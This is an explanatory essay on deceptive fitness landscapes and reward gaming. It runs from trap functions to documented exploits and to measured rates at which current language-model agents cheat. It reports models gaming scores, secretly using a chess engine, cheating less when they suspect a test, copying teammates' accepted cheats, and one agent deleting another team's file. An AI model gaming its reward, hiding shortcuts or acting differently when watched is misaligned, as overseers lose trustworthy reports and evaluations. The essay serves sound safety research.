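# Deceptive fitness landscapes and reward gaming: judging whether a training signal is safe to optimise

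## Fitness landscapes, deception and gamed rewards

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science that solves problems by imitating natural selection. A program generates candidate solutions, scores each one using a rule called the fitness function, keeps those with high scores and varies them to produce new ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) describes such methods as general-purpose tools for cases where nobody has the time, money or knowledge to design an algorithm for the particular problem. The method is convenient because the program needs little except a way of scoring candidates, but the program therefore has no other information about what its designer wants. Since the 1980s researchers have studied how a fitness function can lead a search to the wrong solutions, and people who train AI systems by reward now face what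 looks like a similar problem.

### The simplest evolutionary algorithm

The (1+1) EA, an evolutionary algorithm with one parent and one child, starts with a random string of n bits. In each round it copies the current string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and scores the result. The child replaces the parent if it scores at least as high; otherwise the algorithm discards it.

Practical algorithms usually keep a population of strings, and genetic algorithms also combine parts of two parents. Theorists still spend much of their effort on the (1+1) EA. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (2017) gives the usual reason, that results for the (1+1) EA often hold in a similar form for more complicated algorithms. This is a generalisation from experience and not a theorem.

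A mutation flips one bit on average. For long strings, Lehre and Oliveto's formulas give no flips in about 37 per cent of rounds, exactly one in another 37 per cent, and two in about 18 per cent. The probability of i flips is roughly 1/(i!·e), so five bits flip at once in about three rounds per thousand. Large changes are rare but possible, so the algorithm can in principle get from any string to any other. A simple hill climber, which changes one bit at a time and accepts only improvements, may not be able to.

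### Landscapes

Where a hill climber stops depends on the fitness landscape. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel, 2025) defines a landscape as the set of candidates, the fitness function and the neighbourhood, which determines which candidates count as close to a given one. Bit strings are usually neighbours if they differ in a single bit, so each of the 16 four-bit strings has four neighbours. The landscape metaphor, in which height represents the score, goes back to Wright's work of 1932. A global optimum is a candidate with the highest score. A local optimum is a candidate with no higher-scoring neighbour, so a hill climber that reaches one stays there, however low its score.

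The landscape depends on the search algorithm as well as the score. Weise, Chiong and Tang (2012) point out in *Evolutionary Optimization* that the way a program encodes its candidates, and the operations it uses to vary them, decide which candidates are adjacent and so have a large effect on the landscape's shape. The same score can therefore be easy for one algorithm to climb and hard for another.

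A rugged landscape has many local optima, while a smooth one has only one, which is also the global optimum. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) uses the number of local optima as a primary indicator of ruggedness. In Kauffman's NK model, a family of artificial landscapes, some settings produce about 2ⁿ/(n+1) local optima for strings of n bits, or nearly 50,000 when n is 20. Weise and colleagues add that in rugged landscapes small changes to a candidate often cause large changes in its score, so the search has no reliable trend to follow.

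Neutrality means that a change to a candidate leaves its score the same. *The Road to VEGAS* (2012) defines a plateau, or neutral network, as a connected set of candidates with equal scores. In the extreme example, the needle in a haystack, the string of all ones scores 1 and every other string scores 0, so nothing about the other strings indicates where the needle is. In Weise and colleagues' view, ruggedness is always bad for the search, but neutrality can help. A narrow strip of equal scores may connect a low peak to a higher one, and an algorithm that accepts ties, such as the (1+1) EA, can drift across it. If the strip is too wide, the drift becomes a random walk.

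In most of this work the fitness function is also fixed, so a string that scores 2 in the first round still scores 2 in the millionth. Lobo, in *A philosophical essay on life and its connections with genetic algorithms*, contrasts this with problems whose score changes during the search, such as planning delivery routes while new orders come in. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, says that AI in general typically uses a fixed and fairly simple objective. If a worthless candidate scores well under a fixed function, it scores well for the whole run, and every evaluation in the run is another chance for the search to find it.

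### The four-bit trap

A score is deceptive when its local improvements lead the search away from that score's own best solution. The term does not refer to an AI system lying. The standard example is the trap function. *iBOA* (Pelikan, Sastry and Goldberg, 2008) gives the four-bit version and credits the function to Ackley (1987) and Deb and Goldberg (1991). The score is 4 if u = 4 and 3 − u otherwise, where u is the number of ones in the string.

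| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Strings with that many ones | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose a hill climber starts at 0011, which scores 1. Two of its neighbours, 1011 and 0111, have three ones and score 0. The other two, 0001 and 0010, have a single one and score 2, so the climber moves to one of them, say 0001. From there, the neighbours with two ones score only 1, while 0000 scores 3, so it moves to 0000. It stops there because all four neighbours of 0000 score 2. Both moves raised the score but took the climber further from the best string, 1111, which scores 4 and is now four flips away.

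The inferior solution at the end of such a climb is the deceptive attractor. Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993), in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, note that in a fully deceptive function with one best string, the attractor must be that string's complement, with every bit reversed, so it lies as far from the best string as possible. On the four-bit trap function, every improving step leads away from the global optimum, 1111, except the step onto it from a string with three ones. A climber that compares all four neighbours before moving will take that step, so it reaches 1111 from five of the 16 possible starting points and ends at 0000 from the other eleven. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020) therefore overstates the case in saying that a path of improving scores on a trap function always leads away from the global optimum.

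A search that looks at each bit separately still faces this difficulty when it pools information across many strings. Strings that begin with 0 score 1.5 on average, compared with 1.125 for strings that begin with 1, and the same holds for every other position. A method that tallied which bit values tend to do well would therefore also assemble 0000. Pelikan and colleagues argue that a search has to treat the four bits as a group, because statistics on fewer of them are misleading.

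Once the (1+1) EA is at 0000, selection rejects every child with one, two or three ones, so the algorithm can escape only by flipping all four bits in the same round. The probability of this is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, so escape takes 256 rounds on average. Drawing strings uniformly at random would produce 1111 in 16 draws on average. Weise and colleagues make the point more generally: on a deceptive function, a search that follows the score can do worse than one that ignores it. With a ten-bit trap of the same kind, escape takes 10¹⁰ rounds on average.

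A different set of moves can remove the trap. If the search may also flip every bit of the string in one step, 1111 becomes a neighbour of 0000 and no inferior local optimum remains, even though every string has the same score as before. Researchers dispute how much of the difficulty of evolutionary search in general comes from deception, as Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) recount in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*.

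### A failed search or a wrong score

In the walk from 0011 to 0000, the score correctly ranked the designer's goal, 1111, highest, but the search failed to find it. Reward gaming is a different failure, in which the search raises a score that doesn't correctly measure what the designer wants.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe behaviour of this kind as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Lehman uses the more common name, reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* offers a formal definition of the term, and Lehman illustrates it with an imaginary office robot. The goal is a clean office, but the fitness function rewards the robot for each mess it cleans up, so the robot may discover that it does best by making new messes to clean. The reward for each mess is a proxy, a score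 that stands in for the goal. Making messes to clean them up is an exploit, a candidate that scores high on the proxy but has little value by the goal.

One can tell the two failures apart by asking whether a perfect optimiser of the score would have done the same. A perfect optimiser is an imaginary search that examines every candidate and returns the one with the highest score. On the trap it would have returned 1111, so the climber's arrival at 0000 was a failure of search. If making messes really earns the most reward, a perfect optimiser would make messes too, so the designer has to change the score because improving the search won't help.

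Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether the search or the score is at fault. Suppose the cleaning robot sits motionless in a corner. The score may be sound, but the search has stalled because no small change to the robot's behaviour raises it. Or the designer may have set the penalty for bumping into furniture so high that sitting still really is the best-scoring behaviour. Lehman makes the related point that even with the correct objective, a landscape with many local optima can leave the search with behaviour that its designer would not endorse.

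A designer who mistakes a failed search for a gamed reward will rewrite a score that was fine, which mostly wastes time. Mistaking a gamed reward for a failed search seems worse, because the natural remedy is a stronger search, which finds the exploit in a wrong score sooner.

Nobody can examine every candidate when the candidates are robot controllers or computer programs, so the question usually has no exact answer. A partial substitute is to build an example of the intended behaviour by hand and score it. If the search's result outscores the example, the score ranks the two in the wrong order, regardless of which candidate would score highest overall. If the example scores higher, the search has failed to find the best-scoring candidate. This is only limited evidence that the score is sound, because an exploit that nobody has found yet may outscore both.

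### The trap read a second time

If the trap's scores stay the same but the designer wants 0000, then 1111 becomes an exploit, a string that scores 4 but is worth nothing. By the diagnostic question, the score is now wrong, because a perfect optimiser would return 1111. But the hill climber that starts at 0011 still follows the slope away from the exploit, to 0001 and then to 0000, so the designer gets the intended result despite the faulty score.

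This protection depends on the search being weak. A climber that starts at 0111 and compares all its neighbours goes straight to the exploit. The (1+1) EA takes 256 rounds on average to reach it from 0000 and then never leaves, because no other string scores as high. Someone who watched it for 50 rounds would see nothing wrong about four times out of five. After 1,000 rounds, it has about a 2 per cent chance of still being at 0000.

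The score's best point can therefore be good or bad, and either kind can be easy or hard to reach, which gives four combinations.

| | Easy path to the best point | Hard path to the best point |
|---|---|---|
| Best point is what the designer wants | The search reaches the goal | The search stops short; a stronger search helps |
| Best point is an exploit | Reward gaming, probably early | The exploit stays out of reach until the search gets stronger |

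"Easy" and "hard" here depend on the search method and budget, so a project can move from the right-hand column to the left without any change to its score. That move is progress in the top row, but in the bottom row it can make a reward that has worked well for months suddenly go wrong. A path can also be hard for reasons other than deception. An exploit may sit alone on a plateau, like the needle, with no slope towards or away from it, or it may lie behind many low peaks. A search that misses the exploit may not end anywhere useful. In the second reading of the trap, the search ended at the intended behaviour only because the example put that behaviour at the attractor.

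Reinforcement learning is the predominant way to fine-tune language models, according to *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025). It resembles the evolutionary loop in that the model samples several answers to a prompt, a reward scores them, and answers above the group's average become more probable. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) likens this update to natural selection. One difference is that each update adjusts one model's probabilities over all its possible answers, while the (1+1) EA keeps one string and discards another. Another is that, in Rad and colleagues' analysis, an answer with a starting probability of zero can never gain any, whereas mutation can produce any string.

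## Telling a wrong score from a failed search: documented cases

Stories about optimisers doing absurd things often leave out the score that the intended behaviour would have earned. With that score, or enough detail to estimate it, a reader can tell whether the designer needed a different scoring function or a better search. Most of the cases here come from two collections. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) draws on evolutionary computation and artificial life. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), contains 26 anecdotes from machine learning more broadly, 16 of them new and told by the researchers involved.

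### Digital evolution

In one experiment from the 2020 collection, the experimenters scored programs by how closely their output matched a target output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was no target to compare with.

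The score was wrong in a slightly different way from the cleaning robot's, because a correct program would also have scored perfectly. A perfect optimiser might therefore have returned either a correct program or a worthless one. If a designer's hand-built example only ties with a worthless candidate, that should also count against the score, because more search cannot break the tie. The deletion also raised the scores of every other program in the population, so the fitness function changed during the run.

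Dharna and colleagues retell a related case from 2001. Wilke and colleagues were studying programs that copy themselves and wanted to block every mutation that increased the copying rate. They ran each mutant alone in a test environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because programs had evolved that stopped copying whenever they received the inputs used in the test. Selection rewarded leaving many copies while passing the test, so the best candidate was a program that copied quickly everywhere except in the test. The selection rule was at fault, because a stronger search would have found such a program sooner.

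The evolved radio is harder to classify. Bird and Layzell (2002) wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave, but withheld the capacitors that normally set its timing. Their score rewarded circuits for producing any output signal, for a frequency near 25 kHz and for a steady rhythm. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about. It was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. The scoring program sampled only two milliseconds of output, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signal was steady enough for that long.

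A real oscillator would presumably have scored at least as well, so a perfect optimiser wouldn't necessarily have built a radio. But a useless circuit scored close to the maximum, so the search had almost nothing to gain by continuing. The score seems mainly to blame, because a longer sample would probably have widened the gap between the two circuits' scores.

A strange result can also be correct. Hodjat tested a computing platform called EC-Star on a multiplexer problem, in which a program has to learn which input signal to pass on. Evolution produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to solve it. The experimenters suspected an exploit, ran a solution on every possible input and found that it was right each time. The solution relied partly on the order in which the platform's logic engine evaluated the rules. This counts as a success if the solution will always run on that engine,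 but it is closer to an exploit if the goal was a set of rules that would work anywhere.

### The boat and the crafting table

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The goal was to finish the race ahead of the other boats, but the reward was the game's score, which also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. While circling, it caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove in the wrong direction.

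The boat circled instead of finishing the race because the score was wrong, so a better search would not have fixed the problem. According to the researchers' own account, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, the loop scored more than it is possible to score by completing the course in the normal way, and about 20 per cent more than human players averaged. The loop may still be a local optimum in the strict sense, since nobody has shown that it is the best one available, but a stronger search would then have moved to a higher-scoring loop.

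Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have circled if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had no lagoon. Awarding points for targets could therefore be a reasonable proxy on one course and a bad one on another, so a designer has to judge a reward together with the agent's environment.

A Minecraft agent from 2022 looks similar but gets the opposite diagnosis. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for obtaining items on the way to more advanced tools. Because of a glitch in the game, a player who clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough will see the item appear without having crafted it. The player can't use the item, but the reward function counted it. The agent collected its reward for a crafting table this way, but without a real table it couldn't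 make a wooden pickaxe, so it never reached the later rewards.

According to Dharna and colleagues, a run that uses the glitch ends with a much lower total reward than one that crafts the table and carries on. A perfect optimiser would therefore have made a real table, so the agent's behaviour was a failure of search. The faulty reward still contributed to that failure, because it was deceptive in the same sense as a trap function, with a small immediate gain that drew the agent away from the larger one.

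The researchers avoided the problem without changing the reward. They started from a model specialised in the first few minutes of human games, when players reliably make tables and simple tools, and the behaviour did not occur. They hypothesised that this model started with a stronger tendency to craft items properly. The reward may still not have been entirely sound, because a perfect optimiser might use the glitch for any item it would never need again.

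Other accounts don't establish whether the score was wrong or the search failed. NetHack is a dungeon game that players win by fetching an amulet from the bottom and returning to the surface. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. Dharna and colleagues treat this as a faulty proxy, but they don't compare the agents' scores with the score of a completed game. If winning would have earned more, the agents had at least partly failed at search. Scoring a human's winning game by the competition's rules would settle the question.

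In a later NetHack experiment, a faulty reward did no harm until a better search method exploited it. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained agents to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The environment signalled success when the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent. Their agent triggered this signal 40 per cent of the time, an unprecedented rate, without leaving the first level. It hunted for a yellow mould, ate it and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes every visible monster change its appearance at each step, so eventually one of them looked like the Oracle.

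Earlier algorithms in the same environment had not found this exploit. The researchers speculated that theirs did because it used a language model's judgments of progress to guide exploration, which took the agent to rarer parts of the game. The score had been wrong all along, but for years the searches were too weak to reveal it.

### Evaluators that are themselves models

When designers can't write down a rule for success, they often use a model to score candidates. Samvelyan and colleagues (2024) did this in Rainbow Teaming, which searched for prompts that would elicit unsafe responses from a language model, so that developers would not have to rely only on people trying one attack at a time. The search used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best candidate found in each of many categories. Each prompt's score was a separate classifier's estimate of the probability that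 the response was unsafe.

The search found prompts that elicited unsafe responses, but it also found prompts so unlike ordinary text that the classifier labelled safe responses as unsafe. The algorithm keeps whatever scores highest, so prompts of the second kind filled the archive. The score was wrong, because a perfect optimiser of the classifier's output would also have favoured these prompts.

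The team then replaced the numerical score with a judge that compares candidates with each other. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that this proved more resilient, but the account gives no figures. A plausible reason is that an absolute score lets one anomalous candidate beat all later ones, while a comparison sets its response beside another that may be clearly worse behaved. The judge is still a model, so a long enough search may also find inputs that it misjudges.

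In two other cases, the researchers kept the evaluator and changed the information it received. Pourcel and colleagues (2024) had one language model write programming puzzles and another label the skills each puzzle required. They wanted a varied collection, so they scored it by the number of skill combinations it covered. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the first model wrote code comments claiming skills that the code did not use, and the second model copied those claims into its labels. The researchers then stopped showing the comments to the second model. In a 2017 experiment with human judges, a robot hand meant to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

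### Discoveries from the same process

AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game, it played a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board. Players learn to make that move on the third or fourth line, and commentators thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

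The boat in the lagoon also played unlike any human player. But AlphaGo's training signal was winning the game, which was also the goal, so an unfamiliar strategy that really wins at Go cannot be an exploit. An observer can therefore learn little about whether a result is an exploit from how surprising it is.

A fusion experiment falls between a wrong score and a failed search. Degrave and colleagues (2022) trained a controller to hold hot plasma steady in a tokamak, a reactor that confines plasma with magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds by using coils meant for another purpose. This astonished the physicists, but it strained the machine so much that they asked the team never to do it again. The method was a discovery by the stated score, but the score left out the physicists' need for an undamaged reactor. The team solved the problem by restricting the search.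 They retrained the controller without those coils, and it still controlled the plasma.

### Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. AlphaEvolve uses language models to repeatedly rewrite a program. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function.

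This protects the scoring code but not against everything a candidate may pass to it. While developing the interface with in-house experts, the researchers saw programs raise their scores by returning an unexpected type of data. AlphaEvolve's programs are in Python, where an object can define its own length, so an evaluation function that measures a result by its length may receive whatever number the candidate program specifies. If such an object scores higher than a sound construction, the score is wrong even though nobody has tampered with the scoring code.

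The same users also saw searches fail. One problem was to find kissing numbers, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping. AlphaEvolve did worse when users asked it for the positions of the spheres than when they asked for a program that would search for positions within a time limit. The two versions had the same goal but different candidates and different steps between them. Bäuerle and colleagues also describe runs whose scores rose slowly by chance, without real progress.

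A full run can take several days and thousands of calls to language models, so the team added two checks before it. The user tries out the program and evaluation function in a sandbox and looks at the scores and at pictures of the results, while a critique agent, another language model, scans the set-up for known patterns of reward hacking. Both checks take little effort compared with a full run and seem worth copying. But an agent that looks for known patterns may miss a new one, and the researchers accept that some features of a problem emerge only during a long search. Detecting exploits during the search is a separate task.

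### Selected for surprise

These cases don't show how often scores go wrong or searches fail, because people recorded them for being surprising and nobody counted the uneventful runs. Wrong scores are probably also overrepresented, since a boat circling in flames makes a better story than a search that stalls at a mediocre solution. Collections like these can still establish that a kind of failure happens and show how it came about, and the first-hand accounts are good evidence for both.

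A larger collection has the same weakness. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents involving AI agents, gathered from public posts and sorted by a language model. It labels 217 of them (6 per cent) as reward hacking. The percentage is a share of complaints, not of agent runs, and the site describes the incidents as reports, "not verified events".

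### How often current models game a score

Rates of reward gaming have to come from tests that count every run. In recent tests, researchers give a fully trained model a task with an available shortcut and record how often the model takes it. These tests don't measure how often a training run discovers an exploit or how many real rewards contain one.

Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, published by TechRadar on 6 December 2026, reported in its headline that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The story is almost certainly based on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in them. Three days earlier, Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, had described the same result and named Gray Swan. The test covers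 20 models and 25 scenarios, and its main figure is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated.

An independent test gave higher figures for the two Anthropic models included in both tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported results from an unfinished benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks that offer an obvious way to cheat.

| Model | Cheating in Gray Swan's test | Cheating in peralice's test |
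|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | no figure |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | no figure |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | about 30% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | no figure |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | no figure |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | no figure |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | no figure |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gray Swan's test come from Faisal, who also reports wide margins of error, such as 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5. So the order of models close together in the table means little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan also uses a broad definition. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and sells private ones to AI developers.

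peralice calls the honeypot results very tentative. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the environments, and two of them account for most of its 10 per cent. In one environment it took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. On a programming task with accidental flaws in its scoring, where nobody had set out a bait, Fable 5.2 exploited them.

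If a model cheats less when it suspects it is being tested, a test may understate how much it cheats in real use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic judged awareness of being tested to have shaped a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2, a sibling of Fable 5.2, in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, and by Opus 5.5 in 36 per cent. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the models' behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

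The wording of a task can matter even more. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra (apparently the GPT-6 version, not the later one in Gray Swan's test) plays chess against a strong program. Hoang told Astra that this was a test of "your ability" and that only a win would score. Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. When Hoang changed "your ability" to "your own reasoning", Astra used the engine in only one of ten games, won that game and lost the other nine.

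The scoring was the same under both prompts, and a perfect optimiser would have used the engine under either. Astra gave up a win in nine games because the second prompt made the goal clearer. A trained model therefore does not simply search for the highest score on its task, and how often it games the score depends partly on how well the instructions convey what the score leaves out. Hoang concludes that some apparent cheating is a reasonable reading of an ambiguous task. A commenter replied that this is little comfort, because Hoang found the effective wording by trying 41 versions, and a user needs to know beforehand that a request will work.

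The rate of cheating also depends on what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with about 20,000 agents. When told that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to look at. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, although such agents rarely did so when working alone.

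## What happens to the goal as the score is pushed up

Every proxy measures its goal with some error, but many errors are harmless. To judge a reward, a designer needs to know which errors will still mislead after a search has selected strongly for high scores. That depends on where the errors fall in the ranking of candidates, how large they can get, and whether the search uses the size of the scores or only their order. The next section covers how errors can also stall learning before the score has risen much.

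### Distortions that keep the order

The (1+1) EA uses scores only to compare a child with its parent. Suppose three candidates are worth 0, 1.5 and 2 to the designer, and the proxy scores them 0, 1 and 10. The proxy greatly exaggerates the gap between the second and third candidates, but it ranks all three as the goal does. Given the same random mutations, a run on the proxy would therefore visit the same candidates as a run on the goal. This holds for any search that uses only rankings, with any proxy that preserves the order of the candidates, including ties.

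Best-of-n sampling is one such search. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simple case where this is safe. If the proxy adds the same constant to every goal value, every score is numerically wrong, but increasing n cannot systematically lower the expected goal value.

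When a choice can lead to several outcomes by chance, a proxy that ranks the outcomes correctly can still favour the worse choice. As before, outcomes A, B and C are worth 0, 1.5 and 2 and score 0, 1 and 10. An agent can either take B for certain or flip a coin between A and C. The coin flip has an expected score of 5, against 1 for B, but it is worth only 1 on average, against 1.5 for B. Training on expected reward would therefore favour the coin flip, because C scores 9 more than B but is worth only 0.5 more.

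The same distortion affects a language model trained by reinforcement learning. If the model gives answers A, B and C equally often, their average score is about 3.7. B scores below that, so an update that favours above-average answers makes B less probable. If the answers were scored by the goal's own values, the average would be about 1.2 and B would become more probable. C is best on both scales, so the harm is temporary if the model can learn to give C every time. If the closest it can get to C is a gamble, the harm is permanent.

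An evolutionary search would presumably have the same problem if it averaged each robot controller's score over several trials. A proxy is safe for averages as well as rankings only if it equals a positive multiple of the goal plus a constant, and few real rewards come close to that.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a designer can be certain that raising a proxy will never lower the goal. Their paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, also circulates as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. In their setting, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy's value under a reward is the expected total of that reward, with later rewards counting for less.

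Under one definition, a proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Otherwise, they are unhackable. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a reversal, so a proxy that gives every policy the same value is unhackable but useless.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other two, the proxy and the owner's values form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to their worth. Roughly, a proxy can leave out details as long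 as together they matter less than any single detail it includes.

That second proxy is safe only if the robot either always or never cleans a given room. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, so it scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. It scores 0.9 but has a true value of 1.9, so the proxy ranks the better policy lower.

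Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy that is unhackable and not constant must rank every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does. A small change to a random policy changes its value only slightly. If two policies tie under the proxy but differ in true value, some small change to one of them will therefore break the tie in the wrong direction. So an unhackable proxy can't have any ties that the true reward lacks, and by the same argument the true reward can't have any that the proxy lacks.

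It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still allow the small change in policy.

The result is more favourable for a finite set of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies swap places in the ranking. Just before the swap the two policies must tie, and the reward at that point is the required proxy.

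The first theorem means that a designer training a language model, whose answers are random, cannot expect a formal guarantee from an imperfect reward, though the reward won't necessarily fail. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that no search would meet. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward could fail the definition by undervaluing a policy that solves climate change, even though the robot would never find that policy in training.

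The second theorem is useful for choosing from a shortlist. A designer with 20 versions of a trained model could have experts rate them all, then check whether the proxy reverses the experts' ranking of any pair. If it doesn't, the highest-scoring version is at least as good as every version that scores lower. But the theorem shows only that some suitable proxy exists, which may not be the designer's own, and the check doesn't cover unrated versions produced by further training. An evolutionary search that returns a single bit string also chooses from a finite set, but that set is usually far too large to rate.

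### How large the errors can get

Without a guarantee, the next thing to look at is how the errors are distributed. Suppose the proxy M is the goal value G plus an error, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and independent of each other. Then the average goal value among candidates that score m is

E[G | M = m] = m·var(G) / (var(G) + var(error)).

If the goal and the error have equal variance, a candidate that scores 4 has a goal value of 2 on average. As the score rises, it overstates the goal by more, but the average goal value still rises. If both variances are 1, the best of 100 candidates by score has an average goal value of about 1.8, and the best of 10,000 about 2.7. Even if the error has nine times the variance of the goal, each extra point of score adds a tenth of a point of goal value on average. This kind of error makes the search less efficient, but more search always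 raises the average goal value of the selected candidate.

The result is different when very large errors are less rare. Suppose half the outputs are good, worth 1, and half are bad, worth −1. The table gives the average goal value at a given score for three kinds of error, all independent of the goal. The first is normal with variance 1, the second is exponential with mean 1, and the third is at least 1 and exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x.

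| Score | Normal error | Exponential error | Error with a 1/x tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

A score of 10 comes either from a good output with an error of 9 or from a bad output with an error of 11. Under the normal distribution, an error of 11 is so much rarer than one of 9 that the output is almost certainly good. Under the 1/x tail, an error of 9 is only about one and a half times as likely as one of 11, so the score is only weak evidence of whether the output is good. With a tail like this, which statisticians call heavy, a designer who kept raising the score from 2 to 100 would lose nearly all the benefit of selection.

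The average in the last column approaches zero, the average for unselected outputs, but never falls below it. Selecting for a high score cannot lower the average goal value when the error is independent of the goal, because a better output is then at least as likely as a worse one to pass any given score.

Selection can do worse than that only if the proxy's error depends on the goal value. Suppose goal values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy scores good outcomes correctly but gives a bad outcome a positive score of twice its magnitude. An outcome worth −2 then scores 4, the same as an outcome worth 4. Outcomes near −2 are so much more common than outcomes near 4 that a score of 4 comes from a bad outcome about 200 times as often as from a good one. As the score rises, the average goal value at that score therefore falls without limit.

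Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi that sort the effects of optimising a score into three regimes. In the benign regime, the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and optimisation stays useful. In the weak regime, the correlation between score and goal among top candidates shrinks to zero as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's. In the strong regime, the correlation turns negative and further optimisation lowers the expected goal value, in some cases without limit.

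Mathematicians have proved these results for particular families of distributions, so comparing the two tails is only a guide to whether selection will work. In the table, selection works almost perfectly even though the normal error has a longer tail than the goal, which can never exceed 1.

Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't know which regime they are in, because nobody can write the goal down. They conclude that the strong regime is a plausible default and that developers need to limit how hard they optimise. The first claim is convincing, but not knowing the regime isn't evidence that it is the strong one. Their case for the default depends on a further claim, that complicated human preferences leave many dimensions along which the error can grow. That is plausible for an open-ended assistant but much less plausible for a reward based on checking a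 sum.

### Three outputs

A score with a fixed maximum, such as a mark out of ten, has no infinite tail, but its errors can still dominate because the outcome then depends on which outputs score highest. Suppose a language model gives one of three answers to a prompt.

| Answer | Probability | Goal value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
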